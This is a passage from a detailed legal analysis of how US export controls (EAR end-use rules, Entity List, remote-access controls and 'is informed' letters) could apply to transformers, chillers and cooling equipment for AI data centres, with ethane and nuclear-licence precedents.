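On 13 May 2025 BIS connected these older sections to AI. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reported a finding that access to advanced chips, and to "commodities subject to the EAR", for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in Country Group D:5 countries or Macau. It then described three activities that "may trigger" a licence requirement:

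- exporting such items to a data-centre operator that the seller knows will use them to train models for a company headquartered in one of those places;
- transferring items already at a data centre to a new user or use, knowing that the recipient will train models for such a company;
- as an American person or company, providing any support or service, knowing that it will be used for or may assist such training.

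BIS stated that, for all three activities, the requirement also depends on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence, so a Chinese customer alone does not create it. A seller that knows only that a Chinese online retailer will train a shopping assistant does not meet this condition. The statement does not mention conventional weapons, so a model for designing torpedoes would count only if its user was a military-intelligence body.

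The statement created no new licence requirement. The EAR already contained the binding law, including the prohibition in part 744 on assisting certain weapons programmes and the definition of knowledge in part 772. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* says the statement communicates BIS's enforcement posture, and Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* presents it as a warning aimed especially at foreign data centres with Chinese clients.

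Such a warning still makes it harder for a chip seller to argue that it never considered what a Chinese client's model might be for. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if they had broken no rule. Being listed may be a greater deterrent than a fine for a data-centre operator that depends on American equipment.

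The November 2026 rule has made much of the statement redundant for chips, because it requires a licence for many data centres with Chinese users, even without any link to a weapon. The rule does not cover power equipment, so the link to a weapon still matters for transformers.

BIS probably wasn't thinking of transformers when it wrote the statement, although a policy statement cannot take them out of the regulations. The statement's title does refer to "other commodities used to train AI models", and a transformer is a commodity subject to the EAR. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that a licence requirement can arise even if nothing in the transaction is on the control list. That must be right, because the underlying sections cover any item. But the items BIS gave as examples are all advanced chips or products that contain them. The statement also concerns operators that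 "use these items to conduct training", which describes a data centre's chips better than the transformers that run its building.

### From the transformer to the weapon

Suppose the Malaysian site rents computing power to a Chinese company, which trains a model there and supplies it to a weapons laboratory. The transformer powers the building that houses the training chips, and the laboratory uses the model to design a weapon. BIS does not appear to have published guidance on whether the transformer is then "used in" the weapon's development, so the answer depends on the wording of each section.

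The best textual argument for coverage is in the nuclear section, which applies to items used "directly or indirectly" in research on nuclear explosives or their design. The EAR's definition of development also includes design research and design analysis, so work on a computer qualifies before anyone builds a prototype. A cluster that simulates warheads does this work using electricity that passes through the transformer. If the cluster belongs to the warhead laboratory and has no other purpose, it is hard to see what "indirectly" would cover if not the power supply.

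The argument against coverage is that "use" must have a limit. The calculations also need a roof, a fire alarm and a road for delivery trucks, and if everything necessary for a weapon counted as used in its development, the section would cover nearly anything a weapons laboratory bought. A government might be happy with that result for the laboratory itself, but it would be absurd for a commercial building where the laboratory's supplier was one of hundreds of tenants.

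The objection has more support in the text of the sections on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons. Those sections refer to items used in design, development, production and similar activities, without the word "indirectly". Elsewhere in part 744, BIS used broader language to cover support, such as "supports or contributes to" in the military section. Lawyers normally assume that different words in the same regulation have different meanings. A transformer for a missile laboratory's own cluster might still be covered, since the laboratory would use it for design work, but a seller could reasonably argue that it was not.

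The seller's knowledge is probably the decisive problem in the Malaysian example. BIS judges knowledge at the time of export, and a transformer has to be in place before the chips can run. When the Ohio factory ships it, the developer may have no tenants, and the tenant that later trains the model may not yet have decided to sell it to a laboratory. Suppose the seller thought it 80% likely that a Chinese company would rent the site, 80% likely in that case that the company would train a large model there, and 80% likely that a weapons laboratory would then use the model. The probability of all three happening would be about 51%. The EAR give no figure for a "high probability", but 51% is a poor basis for a case, and real sellers would rarely have grounds for estimates as high as these.

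An American service engineer could violate the controls more easily than the factory that sold the equipment. The policy statement's wording on support covers any service that "may assist" the training, which is an easier test to meet than the one for the original sale. Repairing the site's transformer or gas turbine plainly meets it. The engineer would still have to know that the model was for a weapon or for military intelligence, but this is easier to learn by the time a turbine needs its first major service, because the tenants have moved in and the engineer may have met them.

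None of these sections restricts a cluster merely because its chips are unlicensed. The policy statement repeats a general rule that parties may not proceed with a transaction if they know that a violation of the EAR has occurred or is about to occur. The full prohibition is narrower, covering dealing in or servicing an item when the violation is connected with that item. If a company sells a transformer to a building full of smuggled chips, the violation concerns the chips. An aggressive prosecutor might argue that cooling or powering the chips counts as servicing them. That argument would be stronger against a company that maintained the coolant distribution units than against the maker of the transformer.

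### Power and cooling as evidence about chips

On the same day, BIS also published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), for companies worried that their chips would end up in China. It contains eleven new red flags. The tenth is the warning already mentioned about a data centre's power and cooling, and it also covers physical space. The eleventh concerns a provider of computing power that cannot confirm its users are headquartered outside China.

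The reasoning behind the tenth is that if a company orders 7,500 chips that will need about ten megawatts with their servers and cooling, but its building has a two-megawatt connection, most of the chips are probably going somewhere else. The building's transformers and chillers help to check the buyer's account, but they are not the goods BIS is trying to control.

BIS recommends that sellers obtain a written statement from the data centre that it has the infrastructure for the servers. It considers a site visit or a check by an independent auditor best practice. These recommendations are useful because power equipment is difficult to fake. A shell company that can write a convincing letter would still struggle to show an auditor a working substation with a transformer of the right size.

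BIS advises sellers to find out whether a data centre can run more than ten megawatts of servers with advanced chips, and to look more closely at any site at or above that level, because it could give companies from countries of concern access to many chips. A small power connection raises doubts about where the chips are going, but even when a site has enough power, sellers may have doubts about who will use them. The 100-megawatt site in Malaysia would easily pass the test of adequate power, but sellers would still have reason to ask about its tenants.

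All of this guidance is for sellers of chips and servers. It includes no request that transformer manufacturers report equipping a 100-megawatt building, although they may know about the project long before any chip seller does. In principle, a government could compare deliveries of large transformers with licensed deliveries of chips to find buildings that have power but no chips. It would have to wait before drawing conclusions, because every new data centre is in that state for months.

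The document's recommendations are not regulations, so ignoring them does not in itself violate the EAR. But BIS treats a customer's refusal to give the requested assurances as a possible red flag, and a seller that ignores a red flag risks a finding that it had knowledge.

### A transformer for a named company

The Entity List avoids this chain of inference. BIS sets the licence requirement separately for each foreign party it lists, and many entries require a licence for all items subject to the EAR. The Ohio factory needs a licence to send anything from a transformer to a box of screws to a company with such an entry, whatever the company plans to do with it. For a Chinese company on BIS's list of military end users, by contrast, the licence requirement covers only goods in supplement no. 2, so the factory could still send the transformer.

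This gives BIS a practical way to act on its 2025 warning. If BIS concluded that a Malaysian operator was training models for a Chinese weapons programme, it could list the operator. American suppliers would then need licences to supply the operator with new transformers, chillers and spare parts. Foreign suppliers could still sell it equipment that was not subject to the EAR, so a Korean transformer with little American content might replace an American one.

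The licence requirement applies if the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate or ultimate consignee, or the end user. If a listed operator has a building contractor place the order, the sale still needs a licence because the operator remains the end user. A listed company that only rents computing power in the building never receives the transformer and is probably not its end user, so its involvement would not ordinarily make a licence necessary.

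Subsidiaries are a larger gap. Developers often create a separate company for each site, and, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains, a parent's presence on the Entity List has not traditionally extended to a legally distinct subsidiary. BIS tried to change this with its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule applies a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It adds their stakes together, so two listed companies holding 30% and 20% would meet the threshold. The rule does not cover control below that threshold, so a listed company could own 49% of a data centre and appoint most of its board without triggering the restrictions.

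BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it that day through 10 January 2027. BIS did not change the rule itself, so it will return after that date unless the agency acts again.

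For now, the factory can sell a transformer to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company if the parent is not a party to the sale and no other control applies. It should still ask who owns the buyer. BIS added a 29th red flag for cases where a listed party owns part of the buyer but the exact share is unknown. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty to resolve this red flag continues during the suspension. Large transformers can take years to deliver, and the licence requirement depends on the law at the time of shipment. A factory that accepts an order from such a subsidiary in November 2026 therefore cannot know whether it will need a licence when the transformer is ready.

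## American end-use rules for supercomputers, chip factories and data centres

The weapons sections restrict a cluster because of what someone will design on it. In October 2022 BIS added a section to part 744 that restricts the computer itself and the factory that makes its chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave China's military modernisation and human rights abuses as reasons, but the licence requirement applies if a seller knows that the goods are for a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory in China, even if the seller doesn't know of any link to the military or to abuses.

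Section 744.23 is the closest American law comes to a catch-all control on AI facilities, but it treats chip factories and supercomputers differently. The Ohio factory would need a licence to send its transformers to the chip factory, but would need one for the supercomputer only if BIS told it so.

### Goods for a supercomputer and goods for a chip factory

The EAR define a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), which is enough room for a few hundred racks. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. An AI cluster of 1,500 to 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips would meet this definition, depending on which of the chip's published speeds one uses, and a 100-megawatt site has room for about 71,000. The Chinese internet company's commercial cluster, which fell outside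 all three purposes in Article 4, would therefore count as a supercomputer if its chips were similarly fast.

BIS's *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* restricts exports of certain goods for a broad range of activities, including producing, installing, operating, maintaining and repairing a supercomputer in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The goods are integrated circuits under six entries on the control list, and computers, electronic assemblies and components under six entries, four of which also appear in the first group. Some of these entries cover fairly ordinary electronics. None covers a transformer, turbine or chiller, though a transformer could well count as being for "operation", since a supercomputer cannot run without one. A seller can therefore ship all three without a licence under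 this paragraph of the rule, even if it knows the supercomputer's address, owner and purpose.

The rule for factories that make advanced chips in the same countries covers "any items subject to the EAR" that the seller knows will be used to develop or produce chips there. Advanced chips include processors made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better, and denser memory chips. BIS probably chose the wider scope because a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised goods, many of them unlisted, and losing a valve or filter can stop production, whereas a supercomputer's owner can replace nearly everything except the chips.

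Suppose a Chinese supercomputer centre and a Chinese chip factory each order the same five-megawatt chiller from an American manufacturer. The centre's chiller needs no licence under § 744.23, because its entry on the control list, 1B999, is not among those listed for supercomputers. The factory's chiller needs one if the seller knows that it will cool the production tools or keep the clean room at a steady temperature. A chiller for the factory's office block would not need one, because the block is not used to make chips.

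It remains unclear how close to production an item must be, a problem that also came up with the transformer that powers a weapons laboratory. The section gives no examples. Cooling water for a lithography machine is part of the manufacturing process on any sensible reading, and the machine's power supply arguably is too. The main transformer for the whole site is a harder case, but a seller who knew where it was going would be unwise to ship it without asking BIS.

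Another paragraph of § 744.23 applies when the seller knows that a factory makes chips but not whether they are advanced. It covers only the equipment, materials, software and technology in the control list's electronics category. A further paragraph applies to sites that make chipmaking equipment and covers anything on the control list. That includes the chiller, which is listed under an entry that otherwise matters only for North Korea and Iraq.

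| Site in China | Goods covered if the seller knows the end use | Chiller | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | Named chips, computers, assemblies and components | No licence | No licence |
| Advanced chip factory | Any item subject to the EAR | Licence, if used in production | Licence, if used in production |
| Chip factory of unknown type | Listed electronics equipment, materials, software and technology | No licence | No licence |
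| Chipmaking equipment factory | Any item on the control list | Licence, if used in production | No licence |

The distinction in the last row looks accidental. It is hard to think of a policy reason for controlling a toolmaker's chillers but not its transformers, and BIS was probably thinking of bearings, motors and sensors. Avoiding the facts does not help a seller in the situation one row up, because the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. A factory's website may well advertise which chips it makes.

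The advanced-factory control also does not cover assembly, testing or packaging unless the work changes the technology level of the chip. Joining a processor to its memory is an essential step in making an AI chip, but a plant that did only that could normally buy American chillers and transformers without a licence under this paragraph. BIS invites companies to ask for an opinion if they are unsure whether a step is covered.

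### Cooling parts inside the rack

Transformers and chillers stand well away from the computers, but some cooling equipment sits inside the racks and may count as components, which the supercomputer rule covers. The EAR define a component as an item that is useful only together with a finished product. To be covered, the component must also fall under one of the entries that the rule names. The most relevant is 4A003, for high-performance computers, which includes components "specially designed" for them. Broadly, that term covers a component made for use with a listed computer, but excludes one that its maker developed for both listed and less strictly controlled products.

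A cold plate, the metal plate through which coolant flows over a chip, is the best candidate for a specially designed component. Its maker machines it to fit a particular circuit board, and it has no other use. If the board belongs to a computer covered by 4A003, the plate may well qualify. However, the supercomputer paragraph mentions only components, which the EAR distinguish from "parts", meaning single pieces that nobody would normally take apart. A plate with its hoses and connectors attached is easier to classify as a component than a bare copper plate.

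The pipes that distribute coolant within a rack are less likely to count as computer components, since many of them fit racks from several manufacturers. The coolant distribution unit probably isn't a computer component, because it is free-standing and can serve any liquid-cooled computer, including many too slow to be controlled under 4A003. BIS does not appear to have published a ruling on any of this equipment, but a manufacturer that is unsure about a product can ask BIS to classify it.

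The answer makes little practical difference for now, because cold plates usually arrive already fitted to a server, and the exporter then needs a licence for the server. It matters more for spare parts and for a buyer who has smuggled in chips and wants to build liquid-cooled servers around them. Cutting off the supply of cold plates would inconvenience that buyer, but any competent machine shop can make the plates.

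### How BIS would treat an application

If the Ohio factory had to apply for a licence, its prospects would depend on the customer. BIS applies a presumption of denial for Country Group D:5 and Macau, and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. It presumes approval for end users headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country has majority ownership. An application to supply a Korean company's chip factory in China would therefore have much better prospects than one to supply a Chinese company's factory there. No licence exceptions apply to the supercomputer or advanced-factory controls.

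However, case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial if a foreign-made item performs the same function and needs no licence under the section. This exception suits power and cooling equipment. Advanced lithography machines have few substitutes, but factories in China and other countries make large transformers and chillers. An American exporter could attach a competitor's catalogue to its application and argue that refusing the licence would only give the sale to a foreign supplier.

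BIS could still refuse. It can consider the customer and the technology in a case-by-case review, and it may want to keep American equipment out of a particular building even if another supplier would provide it. But the provision shows a weakness in any control with such a wide scope. Substitutes are easier to find for ordinary items, so extending a control from specialised goods to everything adds many applications that the agency has little reason to refuse.

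The rules for chips have moved in the same direction. In January 2026, a final rule in the Federal Register added another route to case-by-case review under § 744.23, to match a revised licensing policy for advanced computing items.

### A programme for trusted data centres

BIS once described a class of goods by what a data centre needs, though it did so to make exports easier. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) created an authorisation for data centres. BIS would vet an operator in advance, and suppliers could then ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS said the authorisation covered items on the control list "necessary for a data center", with advanced chips as only one example.

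The phrase is broad enough to cover a chiller, which is on the control list and which a large data centre certainly needs. But the chiller's manufacturer gained nothing, because it already needed no licence for most destinations. The transformer was not on the list. The programme was valuable to operators because chips were hard to obtain, and it could not have been used to win concessions over equipment that anyone was free to buy.

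In January 2025 BIS split the data-centre validated end-user programme into universal and national versions with different access and security conditions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The split was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that BIS never enforced. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the scheme and removed the data-centre authorisation. National Law Review notes that the older, general programme for validated end users remains available.

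### Section 744.24 and the customers of a data centre

The supercomputer rule depends on where the machine is, which made it easy to avoid. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The remote-access control of November 2026, in section 744.24, depends instead on who uses the computing power.

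The control leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately, and none of the entries it covers includes equipment for the data centre building. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies to the computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau.

The words "or for" extend the rule beyond the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS, in the rule's preamble, includes customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners could therefore bring the data centre under the rule, so a chip exporter would have to learn something about the business of the data centre's customers.

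Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings, because the rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning separate sites connected to operate as one pool of computing power. If a Chinese tenant rents 400 H100 chips in Malaysia and 400 more at a linked site in Thailand, each site is below the threshold but the total is slightly above it. The two sites would have separate grid connections, and possibly different owners, so their transformer orders would not show that they were linked.

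The exemption for recommender systems excludes those that incorporate generative models, and the operator must file a report to use it, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A Chinese retailer could rent 50 megawatts of computing for recommendations without triggering the licence requirement, but renting two megawatts for a chatbot would trigger it, even if the electrical equipment were identical.

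### When the tenants change

Most export controls depend on the facts on the day of shipment. Section 744.24 also applies if a data centre later starts to use its existing chips for a restricted customer. If an operator in Malaysia installed chips for a European bank in 2027 and rented them to a Chinese company in 2029, the operator would need a licence for the change, even though the chips had not moved.

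If the original supplier ships covered items without a licence, it must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) states that whoever uses or transfers the items for the new purpose must obtain the licence. Without the supplier's warning, an operator in Malaysia might assume that American export law no longer applied to the chips once they arrived.

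No equivalent duty exists for a transformer. It can stay in service for decades, during which the building may have several owners and many tenants, but its manufacturer doesn't have to mention these changes in the sales contract. A similar notice would be easy to add, but it would be hard to say what the owner should do if a prohibited tenant moved in, because switching off the transformer would cut power to every customer it supplies, whereas an operator can switch off one customer's chips.

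Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Their position had seemed more secure in the spring, when BIS (2026) told bona fide operators that its guidance of 31 May 2026 did not, until further notice, require them to stop using or servicing advanced computing items.

BIS also believes that some of these arrangements were never lawful. Section 744.23 also contains the 2023 restriction on supplying chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, which applies to chips "for an entity" of that kind. According to Holland & Knight, BIS asserts in the preamble to the new rule that this phrase always covered chips that such a company bought indirectly, and data centres where it remotely used more than half the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. In BIS's opinion, a Malaysian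 cluster rented mainly to one Chinese company may therefore have been unauthorized long before § 744.24 existed.

This claim is open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act bill, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers from Congress to regulate remote access. That premise is in tension with the idea that BIS had been regulating much of this access since 2023. A control on transformers would not raise the same difficulty, because shipping a transformer from Ohio to Malaysia is plainly an export. But if a court held that renting out the chips was lawful, a control on transformers for "unauthorized" clusters would no longer apply to clusters that were unauthorized only under the disputed rule.

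### What a chip seller has to find out

Under § 744.24, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller cannot rely on its customer's word alone, even when nothing looks suspicious. National Law Review advises that BIS expects the seller to keep records of the information.

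Law firms differ on what happens if the data centre refuses to provide the information. Holland & Knight read the rule as presuming that the seller has knowledge, which would create the licence requirement. Jones Day call the refusal a warning sign, and National Law Review describes it as a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping. Under the second interpretation, the seller could in theory establish the facts from company registers or an independent audit. In practice, a data centre that will not name its customers is unlikely to admit an auditor, so the seller would probably have to apply for a licence or give up the sale under either interpretation.

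Such a presumption would be much harsher for the Ohio factory, whose customer may not have any tenants to name yet. If the customer's failure to name any counted as knowledge, the factory would need a licence for many innocent sites just because it was asked to supply them before they had tenants.

National Law Review reports that BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, and that licence exceptions are unavailable unless BIS provides otherwise. The EAR often exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value. Under the rule, a company that knows of the restricted end use cannot use this exemption for a server containing covered American chips, but a Korean transformer with a few American parts can still qualify.

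The same November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no tenant is Chinese. This requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. The reports must name the parties, the final destination and any additional end users, and give the quantity and TPP of the chips. For a Malaysian site owned by an American cloud company, § 744.24 is therefore likely to be the more important control, because its test of who rents the computing power still applies.

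### From 12,000,000 TPP to one megawatt

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, close to TechCrunch's figure of 750.

Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server's other electronics, the network and the cooling roughly doubles that, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 760 chips need 1,064 kilowatts, or about one megawatt.

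The amount of power equivalent to the threshold depends on the chip. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. If each needs two kilowatts, including cooling, together they draw about 0.7 megawatts. The next generation will probably need still less power for the same TPP. Regulators would therefore have to lower an equivalent megawatt threshold for power equipment every few years to cover the same amount of computing, but could leave a TPP threshold unchanged.

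One megawatt is a sensible scale for controlling chips. It corresponds to 760 H100s, which cost $19 million at an assumed price of $25,000 each, so checking the customer costs little compared with the value of the sale. Few companies sell such chips, and almost nobody buys hundreds of them except for large-scale computing.

The same scale is much too small for a transformer. A single 2.5 MVA unit of the kind installed beside a data hall can supply more than two megawatts. It might cost $100,000, and hospitals buy the same model. The main transformers at the 100-megawatt site are about a hundred times the size of the threshold, and a rule that covered only those would miss a Chinese tenant with one megawatt of chips in a smaller building. A five-megawatt chiller is also too large to match the threshold, since the heat from 760 chips would use only about a fifth of its capacity.

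The threshold also counts only the computing power that restricted customers can use, which an operator can work out from its contracts and its list of chips. A transformer's rating gives the electrical capacity of the whole building, and would be the same whether Chinese companies rented all of the chips or none.

### Notices that could reach a transformer

Both sections also let BIS impose a licence requirement by notice, and under § 744.23 this power is much wider than the supercomputer rule itself. BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "any item subject to the EAR" going to a particular end user if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be used in one of the section's restricted end uses, which include operating a supercomputer. BIS could therefore tell the Ohio factory that transformers for the Chinese internet company's cluster need a licence, without evidence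 about weapons or military users and without amending the EAR.

The notice can be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days. The wording comes from the version of § 744.23 in force since early 2025. The later amendments concerned licence reviews and chip designers, and nothing suggests that they narrowed this power. The factory might object that a transformer in a substation is not "used in" operating a computer, but this objection is weaker than it was for weapons design, because hardly any equipment outside the building is more directly involved in operating a computer than the equipment that supplies its electricity.

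The legal basis is weaker for the Malaysian site. The supercomputer paragraph applies only to machines in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS could try to use the paragraph on chips sent "for an entity" from those places, since its power to give notice also extends to that paragraph. BIS reads that paragraph as covering a data centre rented mainly to a Chinese company. But the paragraph describes who the chips are for and does not mention an activity that a transformer could support, so this would be a bold use of the power.

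Section 744.24 would be a more natural basis if its notice power is equally wide. The "specified items" in National Law Review's summary could be whatever items BIS names in the notice, or only the chips, servers and related technology that the section lists. The rule's subject suggests the narrower meaning, but the supercomputer rule also covers only named electronics, and its notice power extends to everything. A transformer maker would need to check the wording of the section's notice paragraph before assuming that § 744.24 is narrower.

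Whichever section it used, BIS would have to know about the order. The monthly chip reports could help it identify sites in Malaysia. The Malaysian government may soon know more, because its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The government has a reason to follow through, because BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. The disclosures would come too late to stop the first transformers, but they could help BIS stop those for an extension.

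## Letters that impose a licence on one company: ethane, nuclear equipment and AI models

An "is informed" letter would be the quickest way for BIS to stop an American factory from shipping turbines or transformers to a restricted cluster. The government has already used such letters for things that no control list named. In 2025 BIS required two companies to obtain licences before shipping ethane, a raw material for plastics, to China. In 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Each requirement was in force for less than six weeks.

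### How a letter works

BIS gets its legal power to issue these letters from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, and exercises it through notice paragraphs in individual sections of part 744. It must find an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will serve the purpose the section restricts, but it doesn't need proof that a buyer will misuse a particular shipment. The EAR do not define how much risk is unacceptable. Under the Entity List rules, BIS can also tell one exporter that it needs a licence to supply a particular foreign party, without putting that party on the public list.

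Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that Commerce can send a letter without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce can therefore create a licence requirement alone, although the other three departments normally review the applications that follow.

A letter binds only the company that receives it, usually as soon as it arrives. A rival that makes an identical turbine can keep selling it unless BIS writes to that company too or the rival's own knowledge triggers the licence requirement in the same section. The requirement has no fixed end date. Energy Transfer's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors from one of the ethane exporters, reports that the company's letter was to stay in force until BIS changed or withdrew it, or amended the EAR.

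BIS does not publish the letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they often come before public restrictions. In 2022, for example, BIS sent letters requiring Nvidia and AMD to get licences to export their best AI chips to China, weeks before it published a rule for the whole industry. The ethane letters became public because both exporters have listed securities and told their investors. A privately owned factory in Ohio that received a letter would have no such investors to tell, and its competitors might never hear of the letter.

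A company can contest a letter in several ways, but none is quick. It can apply for the licence and argue its case in the application, or ask BIS to narrow the requirement. The EAR also allow appeals against many BIS decisions, but these go to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS. Suing BIS is harder than suing most regulators because ECRA exempts its work from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge a decision as unreasonable. A turbine maker would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and showing that the risk was small would probably not be enough.

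### Ethane, May to July 2025

On 23 May 2025, BIS told Enterprise Products Partners, which runs export terminals on the Texas coast, that it needed a licence to send ethane or butane of at least 95% purity to China. According to the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed six days later, BIS had determined that such exports posed an unacceptable risk of military end use in China or diversion to a Chinese military end user. BIS was specifically concerned about military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces.

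The letter relied on the notice paragraph of the military section, § 744.21. It identified the goods by their tariff code, presumably because the control list had no suitable entry. It applied whenever any party to the sale was in China, so it covered even sales to a plastics maker with no military customers. Enterprise told its investors that ethane is typically used to make ethylene, a basic petrochemical. As Enterprise described the finding, BIS did not identify a suspect buyer or a weapon.

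BIS soon dropped butane, and a letter of 1 June covered only ethane. Enterprise had meanwhile asked for emergency permission to ship three cargoes, totalling about 2.2 million barrels. On 3 June BIS gave notice that it intended to refuse permission for the cargoes, which would not have needed a licence two weeks earlier. Enterprise Products Partners' *BIS Issues Notice of Intent to Deny Applications for Licenses* (2025) reports that the company had 20 days to reply, and that the refusals would become final after 45 days unless it heard otherwise. The 45 days would have ended on 18 July.

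Energy Transfer, the other large exporter, received its own letter on 3 June, eleven days after Enterprise. Its first *Form 8-K* (2025) on the matter describes the same finding in the same terms. For those eleven days, only Enterprise needed a licence to sell ethane to China. OPIS's *US Ethane Exports at Risk after Enterprise Reveals Cargo Denials* reports that a Chinese company's tanker was already waiting at Energy Transfer's dock in the last days of May, so Energy Transfer may not have gained much from the delay. Buyers and shippers could guess that a second letter was coming.

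In 2024 the United States exported about 492,000 barrels of ethane a day, of which 227,000, or 46%, went to China. Enterprise loaded 85,000 of those, and it estimated that total shipments to China had risen to about 290,000 barrels a day in 2025. At that rate the three cargoes were just over a week's trade. Strahan (2025) reported in *US ethane exports slump as China flows blocked* that American ethane exports fell in early June to their lowest level in nearly five years. She put the capacity of the two companies' main terminals at 240,000 and 180,000 barrels a day. Because nearly all the ethane had to pass through these companies' docks, two private letters could restrict the trade almost as much as a published rule.

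On 25 June BIS partly relaxed the requirement. Enterprise Products Partners' second *Form 8-K* (2025) reproduces the letter, which allowed the company to load tankers, sail them to foreign ports and anchor there, even if the ethane was meant for China, but still required BIS's permission to unload. OPIS's *Enterprise Reveals Potential Easing of Curbs on Ethane Exports to China* cites a Reuters report that Energy Transfer had received a similar letter, and that unloading without permission could cost up to twice the value of the cargo. Any safeguard against military use remained, because the ethane could not reach a Chinese factory without that permission. But letting tankers start a voyage of several weeks made sense only if the government expected to lift the requirement soon.

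BIS withdrew the licence requirement on 2 July, with immediate effect, 40 days after the first letter to Enterprise and before the proposed refusals had become final. Somasekhar and Freifeld (2025), in *US paves way to resume ethane exports to China amid trade truce*, counted eight vessels heading to China after the withdrawal. They link the requirement to an American complaint that Beijing was slowing shipments of rare earths, and its withdrawal to the settlement of that dispute a week earlier. Nothing in Energy Transfer's account suggests that BIS had changed its mind about the military risk.

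Ethane is a useful precedent for transformers because it is also an ordinary good with a huge civilian market, and BIS was able to control it very quickly under a section written for military uses. It is little help in judging whether such a control is legal, since neither company challenged BIS in court before the requirement ended.

### Licences for nuclear power plants

Around the same time, Commerce suspended licences that allowed American suppliers to sell to Chinese nuclear power plants. *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (Marine Link, 2025), a Reuters report of 6 June based on four unnamed sources, describes the goods as parts and equipment used with nuclear power plants. Commerce did not publish a list. StratNews Global names Westinghouse and Emerson as American suppliers of nuclear equipment, but this does not establish that either company had a licence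 suspended.

The suppliers held licences, so their goods must already have needed them. Some were probably nuclear power equipment on the control list, but the nuclear end-use section can also require a licence for unlisted goods. The suspension is therefore good evidence that the sales were already controlled, but weaker evidence that every item was listed.

BIS can suspend a licence without notice and without finding a new risk, because it granted the licence in the first place. But a suspension, unlike a letter, requires an existing licence, and a transformer for a Malaysian data centre has none. On 28 May a Commerce spokesperson said the department had suspended some existing licences and imposed extra licence requirements in other cases while it reviewed strategically significant exports to China.

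Nuclear suppliers were also used to asking for permission. The Energy Department separately authorises transfers of nuclear technology, and in 2018 it announced a presumption of denial for one large Chinese nuclear company and for new technology transfers. It presumed approval for equipment that supported continuing projects, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*. Firms in that industry have licensing staff and contracts that allow for refusals, while a company that sells chillers to hospitals may have neither.

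The suspension may have had little effect on China's reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) summarises an article in which an analyst affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that China had replaced many imported nuclear parts, so the restrictions had less force than those on chips. The analyst may have had reasons to play down the damage, but the argument would apply at least as well to ordinary electrical transformers.

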